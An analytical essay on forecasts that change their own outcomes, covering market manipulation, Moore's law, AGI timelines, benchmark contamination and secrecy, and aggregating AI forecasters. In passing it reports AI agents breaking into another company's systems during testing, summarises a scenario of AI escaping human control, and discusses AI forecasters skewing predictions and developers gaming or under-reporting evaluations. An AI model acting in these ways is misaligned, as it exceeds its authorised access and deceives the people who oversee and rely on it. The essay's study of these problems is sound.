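These figures alone don't prove manipulation, because large trades would overturn some results whatever their purpose. A dealer who had sold the contracts, for example, might buy Bitcoin to protect against a loss. But a dealer has almost no risk to protect against when one side is nearly certain to win, and would normally buy gradually rather than in the last ten seconds.

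Dai and colleagues identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and roughly broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the suspicious windows. But the researchers chose the accounts because they had made money in those windows, and could not observe anyone's intentions, so some of the 821 may just have been lucky.

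A change in the rules provides stronger evidence. From 14 August, Polymarket settled the contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so pushing the price during just the last ten seconds had a sixth of its former effect. The bursts of late trading largely disappeared. The researchers applied the same method to the 79 days before the company began to change its rules and found 921 suspicious accounts that had made $7.4 million. Over an equally long period afterwards, those accounts made $8,000. Accounts chosen for their past profits would probably have done worse in any case, but that would not explain why late trading also fell so sharply.

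Longer contracts were also harder to steer. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same settlement rule as the original five-minute one, but trading on Binance rose by only about 7% near its close. The price has more time to move well away from its starting point in a longer contract, so a late attempt to move it is less likely to decide the result.

Earlier research on prediction markets found that when a manipulator pushes a contract's price away from the true probability, other traders can profit by pushing it back, and the price may even become more accurate. This protects a forecast against misleading bets, but not against a manipulator who changes the event itself.

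The study may have had a performative effect of its own. Publicity about it may have prompted Polymarket's new rule, which made the study's accurate account of the manipulation out of date. The first version appeared on 30 June, Bloomberg reported on it on 15 July, and Polymarket announced the rule on 30 July.

### Moore's law as a target

A forecast can also become a target for people who have not bet on it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he revised the forecast to every two years. The forecast became known as Moore's law, although it describes what an industry did and is not a law of physics.

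*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, describes how Moore's law turned into a plan. By the 1990s the American semiconductor industry's association was using it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which set out what companies would need and when. A shared schedule matters because a new chip requires new machines, materials and design software at the same time. A company that makes only the machines will lose money if it is ready three years before everyone else.

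Moore said in 1996 that such a trend becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knows that it will fall behind if it doesn't keep up. Each company's best choice depends on how fast it expects its competitors to move, just as each depositor's choice in a bank run depends on what the other depositors do.

Physics and demand could explain the trend without Moore's forecast. Smaller components made chips cheaper and faster, customers bought more of them, and the sales paid for the next generation of factories. Companies would have wanted to make components smaller even if Moore had never published his forecast. He also based it on growth before 1965, which it cannot have caused.

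Both explanations can be partly right, because physics and demand could limit the possible growth rates while the forecast determines which of them occurs. Doubling every two years means growth of about 41% a year. Suppose that physics and the available money would allow any rate from 25% to 55%, and that each company invests just enough to keep up with the rate it expects from the others. Any forecast in that range would then come true. A forecast of 80% would fail because nobody could build the chips, and a forecast of 10% would fail because a company could easily profit by moving faster.

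Moore's remark is one well-placed participant's opinion and cannot settle how much the forecast mattered, but company records might. If companies treated the roadmap as a target, those that fell behind it should have spent more to catch up, and those ahead of it should sometimes have waited for their suppliers. Progress would then have stayed unusually close to the published rate. If only physics and demand mattered, companies would have had no reason to change their plans when they drifted from the roadmap.

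### Do AI timelines speed up AI?

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) influence its development in a similar way. They define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon attracts money and talented staff, which may make it arrive sooner. It may also encourage a race, because a company or government that expects a rival to build AGI within a few years has a reason to hurry. A forecast that AGI is far away may reduce investment and slow its development.

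Other people publish short timelines as warnings. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In it, rapidly improving AI systems escape human control and eventually kill everyone. In an alternative ending, governments step in to limit AI development. If the scenario persuaded governments to do that, it would be a self-defeating forecast, like a frightening epidemic projection that leads to a lockdown.

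One forecast can prompt both actions that help make it true and actions that help make it false. Suppose moving the published date of AGI 12 months earlier attracts enough money to bring the actual date 4 months earlier, but also prompts enough caution to delay it by 3 months. AGI then arrives 1 month earlier overall, so the forecast is weakly self-fulfilling, with a slope of 1/12. If caution delayed AGI by 5 months instead, the forecast would be self-defeating. These numbers are invented, and the RAND report gives no estimate of either effect.

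Frightening forecasts may not make people more cautious. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reports concerns that dramatic AI timelines could make people fatalistic or encourage them to race. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. The experiment on fatalism about Covid-19 shows that a fatalistic reaction is possible, but it concerned a different danger.

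As in elections, the news that changes a forecast also reaches people directly. An impressive new AI model leads experts to predict earlier dates and investors to spend more. To separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the news, researchers therefore need forecasts that differ for reasons unrelated to news about AI.

Surveys could be used to test whether forecasts affect behavior. Sarma and colleagues note that a question's wording can move experts' estimates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same. Researchers could show investors or officials one of two real survey results, chosen at random, and then track what they funded or proposed. If the two groups behaved alike, the RAND report's claim that forecasts drive funding would look doubtful. Correcting a programming error in a published timeline model could provide another test. If the correction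 moved the forecast by three years and investment then changed, the change in investment could hardly be a reaction to progress in AI.

Later events cannot show by themselves that *AI 2027* made anyone more careful. In January 2026, Kokotajlo and his coauthors expected AI to do AI research autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive around 2034, both later than in the scenario. Kokotajlo attributed the later dates to slower progress than the scenario described, which could have happened even if nobody had read it. Better evidence would be a particular decision, such as a delayed product or a new law, whose makers cited the scenario and had planned something else before reading it.

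### When developers announce dates

AI companies make forecasts about technology that they are building. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at about 6%, mainly because it would require progress far faster than the trend at the time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that his company aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he admitted that it might completely fail to do so.

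A company can make such a date come true by working harder or by applying the label to a less capable system. The second method changes the measurement, as heating the Paris sensor would. To make relabeling harder, Redwood Research's post lists tasks that powerful AI should be able to do, including nearly all AI research without human help. Under its criteria, the forecast is false if AI systems clearly cannot do any of these tasks by the start of July 2027.

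Even if OpenAI meets its goal on time, that won't prove the date mattered, because the company may have chosen a date it already expected to meet. Internal records would be more informative, since they might show that managers moved staff or computing power to a project because it was behind schedule, or shortened safety tests to meet the deadline. To find out whether the announcement affected competitors, researchers could check whether those companies changed their plans after hearing the date but before OpenAI published new results. In Anthropic's case, researchers would need evidence that officials already knew how capable existing systems were and changed a policy because of the date.

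By September 2026 some of the same executives were calling for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Altman agreed that the pace needed to be controlled. Years of warnings may have contributed to this, but so may an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A historian could check whether the executives privately favoured slowing down before July, and whether those who had taken the forecasts most seriously acted first. The historian could also check whether the companies changed their training and release schedules, because calling for a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

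### Predictions about AI as training text

Predictions about AI can also affect AI systems directly, because developers train language models on text that includes these predictions. During pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word of a text. If stories and articles often describe AI systems that deceive people, the model learns that deception is a likely way to continue a passage about an AI system. Developers later train the model to reply as an AI assistant, and some of what it learned about AI systems may carry over to those replies.

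In experiments on pretraining, researchers found that models trained on text about misbehaving AI became more likely to misbehave, while artificial documents about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect. Because the researchers chose the text, other changes in the world cannot explain the difference, as they might in most studies of human audiences. But the researchers also chose how much of this text the models received, so the results show what happens when such text becomes more common, not how much existing warnings have affected the models people use.

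Researchers at OpenAI found a less lasting effect. They trained models on documents about well-behaved AI in an intermediate stage, after most of the pretraining. The improvement faded quickly during reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for completing tasks well. It also did not carry over to tests in which the model acted as an agent, working through a series of steps by itself. The effect of documents about badly behaved AI faded too.

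These findings are compatible, because results may depend on the order and amount of training and on the kind of test. A model might describe itself differently after reading many stories about friendly machines and still behave the same way when rewarded for finishing a programming task. If the OpenAI result holds for other models, developers' choice of rewards matters more than whether the public writes hopeful or gloomy predictions.

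Some people are trying to use the effect deliberately. Aaron Silverbook received a $5,000 grant to generate about 5,000 novels in which AI turns out well, although it was still unclear how to get developers to train on them. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has suggested a more precise version, in which a developer would write documents claiming that a new technique had given a model a particular character, then train the model on them. If the training produced that character, the claim would be true, and the documents would be a fixed point. If later training erased the documents' effect, as in OpenAI's experiment, the claim would become false again.

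## Choosing what to publish

Forecasters who expect people to react to a forecast can adjust the number, give a range, withhold the forecast until the event is over, brief only a few people, or forecast the result of each possible response. Their choice affects what readers can do with the forecast before the event and how well they can check it afterwards.

### Six ways to release a forecast

Suppose a health agency expects 20,000 people to need hospital treatment for flu this winter. If it publishes that number, ministers can act on it, traders can bet on it, and in spring anyone can compare it with the actual total. If the health minister has promised emergency measures whenever the forecast is above 18,000, publishing the number also obliges the minister to introduce them.

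The agency could instead publish a range, such as a 90% chance of between 12,000 and 30,000 patients. This shows readers how unsure the agency is, but one winter hardly tests it. Even over 20 winters, a perfectly calibrated agency would expect only two misses. People can also still react to a range. The minister can point to whichever end suits him, and other readers may ignore the width, as people seemed to ignore the margin of error in Westwood and colleagues' survey. A wide enough range will be correct however people react, but it won't help a hospital decide how many nurses to hire.

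If the agency keeps its forecast secret until spring, nobody can react to it, and ordinary scoring rules work again. To prove that it did not alter the forecast later, the agency can publish a hash in the autumn, which is a short string of characters computed from the forecast. Anyone can recompute the hash in spring, but nobody can work out the forecast from it. The agency should add random text to the forecast before computing the hash, because otherwise a reader could hash every plausible number and find the match. It should also announce how many forecasts it has sealed, because otherwise it could seal fifty and reveal only the most accurate. Hospitals cannot use the forecast to prepare while it is secret.

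A private briefing lets hospital managers prepare without giving the public anything to react to. The forecast can still change the outcome, because the managers act on it. The public cannot check the forecast, and anyone at the briefing who owns shares in a vaccine maker has an unfair advantage. If someone leaks the forecast, it becomes public at a time the agency did not choose.

The agency could also publish a conditional forecast, with one figure for a winter with a vaccination campaign and another for a winter without one. Finally, it could publish its method without the result, so that experts could look for mistakes before the winter starts. But if the data are public, somebody will run the model and announce the result. People who want a particular result will also know which data to change, as loan applicants do when they close credit lines to improve their scores.

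| What the forecaster releases | What readers can check | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | Its error, once they know the result | Act on it, bet on it or treat it as a target |
| Range | How often results fall inside it, over many forecasts | Act on whichever end suits them |
| Delayed release | Its error, without any reaction to allow for | Nothing until the event is over |
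| Private briefing | Nothing, unless someone publishes it later | Insiders can prepare or profit |
| Conditional forecast | Only the figure for the response that occurred | Compare responses and choose one |
| Method without its result | The reasoning and the data | Run the method, or change the data |

Delaying publication suits a forecaster who mainly wants to test a theory without influencing the outcome. When people have to make a decision, a conditional forecast is usually more useful because it shows what their choice would change.

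### When a conditional forecast is sure to exist

Conditional forecasts solve the problem of the government that imposes social distancing only if the published chance of an outbreak is above one half. No single forecast was correct in that case, so Boeken and colleagues replace it with two, a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The government compares them and imposes distancing, and no outbreak follows. Both forecasts are correct, since there would have been an outbreak without distancing. Publishing them affects whether the government imposes distancing, but not the chance of an outbreak once that choice is made.

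To find out when this works in general, Boeken and colleagues draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the outbreak example, there is one path from the forecast to the outcome:

forecast → distancing → outbreak

Anyone who knows whether the government imposed distancing learns nothing more about the outbreak by also learning what the forecast was. The response therefore blocks the path. If F is the forecast, A the response and Y the outcome,

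P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

where do(F) means that the forecaster sets the forecast to F. The right-hand side doesn't contain F, so it is the only correct conditional forecast, and publishing it cannot make it wrong.

Boeken and colleagues proved that, for any such diagram, two statements are equivalent:

- The response blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome.
- A correct conditional forecast exists, whatever the size and form of the effects along the arrows.

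If even one path stays open, some pattern of reactions that fits the diagram makes a correct forecast impossible. Other patterns may still allow one, such as the continuous reactions that Grunberg and Modigliani assumed. The theorem is therefore about what forecasters can guarantee when they know only what affects what.

A conditional forecaster only has to know which responses to the forecast could change the outcome, and doesn't need to predict whether ministers will act. This is often easier than knowing the whole response function, which a forecaster must know to find a fixed point.

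The guarantee can fail when a hidden cause affects both the response and the outcome. Suppose half of all winters bring a severe strain of a virus, and ministers learn from hospitals which strain is circulating but the forecaster does not. With distancing, the chance of an outbreak is 40% for the severe strain and 10% for the mild one. If the forecaster publishes an alarming figure for the chance of an outbreak without distancing, ministers impose distancing every winter, and outbreaks follow in 25% of winters. If the figure is reassuring, they impose distancing only when they know the strain is severe, and outbreaks follow in 40% of the winters with distancing. The chance of an outbreak given distancing therefore depends on the forecast, even though distancing is equally effective in both cases. The forecaster can restore the guarantee by giving separate figures for each strain.

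### Climate scenarios

Boeken and colleagues take their real example from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC projects global temperatures for several scenarios of future emissions. An alarming projection may persuade governments to cut emissions, but it doesn't change how much warming a given quantity of emissions causes. Publishing a projection can therefore affect temperature almost entirely through emissions.

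Publishing a projection of flood damage can change the damage even if the projection is conditional on emissions. People who read it may build sea walls or move inland, which reduces the damage even if emissions stay the same. To account for this, a forecaster would need scenarios that specify both emissions and coastal defences.

Scenarios also leave out how likely each one is, which many readers want to know. Suppose there are only two, with warming of 2°C if emissions are low and 4°C if they are high. If the probability of low emissions is p, the expected warming is (4 − 2p)°C. Publishing the scenarios may change p, so anyone who needs a single expected figure must still account for the effect of publication. A government choosing an emissions policy can manage without p because it is deciding which scenario to aim for, but a farmer planting an orchard can't choose the scenario and needs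 to know which is likely.

Actual emissions will never match any scenario exactly, but researchers can test an old climate model by running it with the emissions that did occur and comparing its result with the measured temperature. This tests the model on the emissions path the world took and gives less information about its accuracy on very different paths.

### Where conditional forecasts fail

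People may respond in a way that the forecaster did not list, and they have more reason to do so the more alarming the listed options are. Suppose ministers read that an outbreak is certain without social distancing, want neither the outbreak nor the distancing, and pay infected people to stay at home. If this prevents the outbreak, the forecast for a winter without distancing was wrong because ministers read it. The forecaster could add a category for any other response, but can't give a useful figure for it without guessing what the response will be.

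A forecast may also act through several channels at once. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans mostly stayed away from businesses by choice and not because of legal restrictions, so a forecast could change the outcome even if it had no effect on policy. Suppose that, without a distancing order,

chance of an outbreak = 0.9 − 0.5 × published chance without an order

because frightened people avoid one another. A forecaster who ignores this publishes 90%, and the true chance turns out to be 45%. The correct figure is 60%, since 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The forecaster has to solve for a fixed point after all, and there may not be one if everybody takes fright at the same threshold.

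If each forecast assumed a level of public caution as well as a policy, publishing it could no longer affect its accuracy by changing how cautious people are. But three policies, four levels of caution and three levels of vaccination would already require 36 forecasts. Ministers also can't choose how cautious people will be, so they would still need to know how much caution each policy would produce.

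Some of the forecasts are never tested, which is why the analyst in the book cover example could profit by lying about the cover that nobody used. Honest mistakes can also go uncorrected. If a health agency wrongly believes that an outbreak is certain without distancing, and the government always trusts it and orders distancing, there will never be a winter without distancing to show that the belief is wrong.

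One remedy is to choose the response partly at random, so that each has some chance of being tried. The scorer then divides each score by the probability of the response that occurred. If response a has probability P(a) and its forecast would earn a score of S(a), the forecaster's average payment is

the sum over all responses of P(a) × S(a)/P(a) = the sum of S(a)

The probabilities cancel, so the book cover analyst would gain nothing by steering the publisher toward the cover that is easier to predict, and would do best by giving honest forecasts for both covers.

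Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to taking a bad option at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. A navigation service could easily send a random 1% of drivers down a road it expects to be slow. But a government that skipped distancing in a random 1% of winters would risk lives to test a forecast, wait a century on average for one observation, and then give that observation a hundred times its normal weight.

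Hudson offers another remedy for when two forecasters compete, which is for the decision maker to always pick an option they disagree on, if there is one. When both forecasters know the true probabilities, this rule gives them a strict incentive to be honest about every option. But real experts honestly disagree about many things, so a government that followed the rule might choose a policy just because experts disagreed about it.

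### Publishing a test or publishing what a system can do

AI forecasts have all of these weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts of AI progress, because a government can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would change that chance. These forecasts would estimate how timelines depend on investment, strategy and diplomacy. But nobody can list every response to a forecast of powerful AI, and only one combination of them will happen.

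Another approach is to focus on the measurements behind the forecasts. Researchers who test AI systems can publish evaluation protocols, which set out what they will measure, how, and what result would count. They can also publish capability details, which describe what a particular system did, which methods got it to do so, and where it failed.

A protocol published in advance lets everyone check a forecast by the same standard, and makes it harder for a company to claim success by relabelling a weaker system. It also lets people commit to a response before they know the result. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments name events that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. A government that does this depends less on forecasting the right date. But if reaching one of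 these thresholds would bring stricter rules, developers have a reason to avoid reaching it, or to avoid reporting that they have.

More often, developers have a reason to score highly. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes the most influential benchmarks as roadmaps for later research as well as measurements. They serve as targets, much as Moore's law did. Aiming for a high score is helpful if the benchmark measures what people want from AI, but a developer can also raise the score by training a system on the test questions or on close copies of them.

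Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. If both sets had been equally hard for GPT-4, the chance of all ten successes falling among the older problems would have been 1 in 184,756. The recent problems may have been harder, but memorisation is the more obvious explanation. Sarma and colleagues report similar evidence from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When researchers removed one of the answer options from a question, GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57% of the time.

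A forecaster who extrapolates from contaminated benchmark scores will expect useful AI too early. If the forecast is about the scores, publishing it may encourage developers to train for the benchmark, making the forecast come true without the progress it was supposed to indicate.

### An early case for sharing details

Capability details help the public and governments judge how much to worry, but they also show rival developers what is possible and which methods work. Those developers also learn what to fix next from a list of failures.

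Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center had one of the first teams testing AI agents for dangerous abilities. When the team described its tests in 2023, it left out transcripts and the design of its agents. Christiano argued that year for sharing much more. He thought that developers who underestimate their own systems take too few precautions, and that governments respond mainly to what systems can demonstrably do. He also argued that the people advancing AI fastest already know its abilities well, so publication mostly informs everyone else.

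He accepted that publication would also attract investment and speed up AI. But he thought that early work on agents would use up easy improvements that would otherwise arrive later, when AI was more dangerous. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would give back half a day later, and that a later day would be worth about two of today's, because many more people would by then be working on safety. On these figures the effect of the acceleration is

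−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0

and sharing is worthwhile for its other benefits alone. If only a fifth of a day came back, the acceleration would cost the equivalent of 0.6 days. Christiano considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible, so even the sign is uncertain.

His overall estimate was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harms, but he called this a "wild guess", and nobody has measured either. By his reasoning, less of the lost time is recovered in a field that already attracts heavy investment, so the argument for sharing was strongest while few companies were building agents.

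### Public design, private content

As a compromise for benchmarks, Truong and colleagues propose publishing what a test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so, while keeping the questions, the answers and the rules for scoring them private. They model this on the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

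Test questions are harder to keep secret when the test taker is an AI system. A student remembers only a few questions, but an evaluator testing a commercial AI system usually has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the developer can record it. The evaluator could avoid this by running the system on their own computers, if the developer allowed it.

Evaluators can also hide which results will count. Suppose developers know that a test covers coding and safety, and that a coin toss will decide which one determines the ranking. A cautious developer will work on both. Truong and colleagues take this idea from an economic model. In that model, hiding the criterion works best if the developer dislikes risk and knows better than the evaluator which skill it can improve more easily.

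Hiding the scoring rules creates a problem that the proposal doesn't resolve. A government that promises to act when a system passes a threshold has to publish the threshold, or nobody can tell whether it has kept its promise. It could publish the threshold and keep only the questions secret, but developers would then know what score to aim for or avoid.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, reach a similar compromise through a model of how benchmarks lose their value. In it, a question's usefulness is

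(how close its difficulty is to the limit of current systems) × (1 − exposure)

where exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become to developers. Publishing questions raises exposure, whereas publishing procedures lets outsiders find faults without raising it. When the total usefulness of a benchmark's questions halves, the random variation in its scores quadruples. They recommend a protected and regularly renewed pool of questions, public procedures and independent management. They also want public funding, because a private producer earns only part of what a good benchmark is worth to society. The model shows how these recommendations fit together but doesn't measure how fast real benchmarks decay.

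### What evaluators should disclose

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has published similar guidance through ISED, the country's innovation department. *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default. Evaluators should state the purpose of a test, its method, the exact version and settings of the system, any conflicts of interest and the uncertainty of the results. For example, if a system answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so the test could not settle a forecast that AI would reach 85%.

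The guidance advises evaluators to withhold dangerous information (such as instructions for making weapons), ways to bypass a system's safeguards, and test questions that might end up in training data. Under the guidance, the public should get enough to understand the results, governments and other trusted bodies can see more under suitable controls, and developers may need full details of the weaknesses in their own systems.

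For dangerous subjects, experts can also publish questions with cryptographic hashes of the correct answers. Anyone can then check a system's answer by hashing it, but the hashes don't reveal the answers to people who don't already know them. This works only for questions with one exact answer that is hard to guess, since anyone could find the answer to a yes-or-no question by hashing both "yes" and "no". It also relies on developers to report their own scores honestly.

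ISED suggests keeping some benchmark questions secret as a control for the published ones. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and a system gets 90% of the published questions right but only 80% of the secret ones. If 50 questions are secret, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, so the gap could be chance. With 100 secret questions, the margin falls to about 8 points, and the gap is evidence that the published questions have leaked. ISED argues for withholding a large proportion of the questions, because developers can also use published ones to generate similar questions for training.

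### How much secrecy can protect

Dave and colleagues simulated six AI developers competing for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds, with funders, a regulator and the media also reacting to benchmark scores. Replacing public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions are secret, brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few.

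For example, suppose a system scores 90 for coding and 50 for communication, and customers care equally about both, so their satisfaction is 70. A public benchmark that gives coding a weight of 60% produces a score of 74. If the private version gives coding 80%, the score rises to 82, and the gap between score and satisfaction grows from 4 points to 12. With equal weights, the gap would disappear. The benchmark's weights therefore matter as well as whether it is private. Dave and colleagues chose many of the simulation's weights by hand and present its results as hypotheses to test, so the results don't show how often private benchmarks would backfire in practice.

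Publishing a test's design can help developers train for it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that exposure to a benchmark's questions may affect performance, and so may exposure to its description, typical solutions or repeated public discussion. Meta showed that developers don't need to see any questions when it entered Llama 4 Maverick in LM Arena, a ranking in which users supply the questions and vote for the answers they prefer. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta entered a version tuned for conversational style that differed substantially from the model it released.

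*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and concludes that a private test set deals with only one. One of the others arises during a test run, so nobody can rule it out when the benchmark is released. Whoever publishes the score is best placed to disclose it. Only 13% of the documents examined reported how much effort the testers put into getting the best performance from a system. That figure is rough because independent coders often disagreed about how to classify the documents.

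### Who is left with the information

The main objection to withholding is that developers may become the only people who know what their systems can do. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Strategic Evaluation* that developers often have private benchmarks that outside evaluators cannot see. Sarma and colleagues add that companies hold the best evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research, such as internal productivity figures. Outside forecasters have to rely on what the companies choose to report, and the companies have an interest in what the evidence shows.

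Keeping a test secret from the public doesn't necessarily keep it from developers. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them and other outsiders learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Access does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders had no way to check.

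Secrecy works better if someone independent of the developers holds the secrets. In its guidance, ISED proposes that impartial third parties keep the private questions and run the tests, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies share internal data with regulators or a trusted consortium. Truong and colleagues rate Scale AI's private SEAL rankings as well protected against leaks but only moderately trusted, because a company runs them and outsiders can see little of their design. An independent evaluator could publish its design, funding and results while keeping the questions secret, and let a second evaluator inspect the questions. Both evaluators could report only on systems that developers let them test.

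## Human aggregation between forecasting systems and the public

Another response is to place people between the forecasting systems and the public. Several AI systems each estimate the chance of an event, and a panel of people makes its own estimates. The panel then weighs all the estimates and publishes only the combined figure. The public never sees what any one system predicted, so a system that skews its forecast to influence the event can move the published number only a little.

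A health agency might ask ten systems for the chance of a severe flu season and put the same question to a group of epidemiologists. The group could give more weight to systems with good records and throw out a forecast whose reasoning made no sense. How well this works depends on whether the systems are independent of one another and the people are independent of the systems. It also takes time, and it may make the forecast worse if the systems forecast better than the people do.

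### AI forecasters in 2026

When the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched a new benchmark in February, professional forecasters were still more accurate than AI models. Metaculus projected that models would overtake its ordinary users by April and the professionals by mid-2027. It based these projections on well-known models answering a standard prompt. Startups get better results by adding software that leads a model through a long research process. Several enter their systems in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars.

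People took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup, and a system built by the startup Preseen came third, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that an AI system would win the summer Cup, and one did on 5 September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with people third and fourth.

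Luck can strongly affect results on only fifty questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, treats such results more as exhibition matches than as strict tests. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, offers a larger comparison. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity on the benchmark with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied that the human forecasts all dated from July 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving.

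On ordinary questions about the next few months, the best systems and the best people are probably close in accuracy. The comparison is less certain for other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasts. Long-term forecasts are hard to test, and both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the pace of AI progress.

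### Ten forecasters instead of one

Averaging weakens the incentive that led the airline analyst to publish 0% when the true chance of bankruptcy was 20%. The calculation below is an illustration and does not come from a published study.

Suppose that suppliers see only the average of ten forecasts, and that

chance of bankruptcy = 0.2 + 0.4 × published average

Each forecaster receives a Brier score for his or her own report and takes the other nine reports as given. Raising one report by a percentage point raises the average by a tenth of a point, and so raises the chance of bankruptcy by only 0.04 points. The best-scoring report still satisfies the equation from the single-forecaster case, in which the error equals the forecaster's influence times the distance of the report from 50%. If all ten settle on the same report, p, then

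p − (0.2 + 0.4p) = 0.04 × (p − 0.5)

which gives p = 0.18/0.56, or about 32.1%. The true chance is then 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.321, or about 32.9%. The published figure is wrong by less than one percentage point, whereas the lone analyst's was wrong by 20.

| Independent forecasters | Each one reports | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| 10 | 32.1% | 32.9% |
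| 100 | 33.2% | 33.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the second and third forecasters. The reward for lying also shrinks. The analyst gained $22 by lying when she was alone, but at the same rate of pay she can gain only about 5 cents if nine colleagues report the correct 33.3%. Paying each forecaster for beating the others, as in Hudson's joint scoring, would remove the remaining gain.

All of this depends on the ten systems acting separately. If one company runs all ten and wants the best total score, it can lower every report at once. The average then moves as far as a single forecast would, so all ten report 0% and the true chance falls back to 20%. Three companies running three systems each would behave like three forecasters. A developer might also have motives besides accuracy, and *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists deliberate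 bias by developers among the risks of AI forecasting.

The panel could publish the median instead of the average. If ten systems all report 33% and one of them switches to 0%, the average drops to 29.7% but the median stays at 33%. The median is safer than the average when one system deviates, but worse when a large group switches together. If six of the ten switch to 0%, the median drops to 0%, while the average drops only to 13.2%.

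People's own estimates also reduce a system's influence. Suppose there is only one system, the panel knows that the correct public forecast is 33.3%, and the published figure is the average of that number and the system's report. The system's best-scoring report then rises from 0% to 27.8%. But an employer who pays the panel for the accuracy of the published figure recreates the original problem, because the panel controls that figure completely and would do best by publishing 0%. A flat salary avoids this but gives the panel less reason to work hard.

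### Correlated errors

Forecasting systems can make the same mistakes without coordination, since developers train them on much the same text. Averaging forecasts cancels errors only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. In the preprint *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions whose answers were already known. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the pairs.

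If k forecasters have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent forecasters would. For three models and a correlation of 0.77, this is 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Spiro gives 1.3. Either way, someone who consults all three gains little over someone who consults one.

The correlation overstates how much the models have in common, because each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters predict a series of fair coin tosses, and each puts the chance of heads at 50%, plus or minus a random slip of about 10 points. Both will be about 50 points too low when a coin lands heads and about 50 points too high when it lands tails, so their errors will have a correlation of about 0.96 even if their slips are independent. Spiro compares the 0.77 with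 correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that an earlier study found among people, but a fair comparison would use individual people's forecasts of the same 568 questions.

All three models' probabilities for "yes" were too high on average, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared bias. The average of the three was therefore still about 11 points too high. The models are old by late-2026 standards, and Spiro gave them only each question's title and background. Systems that do their own research might differ more from one another, or they might all use the same news.

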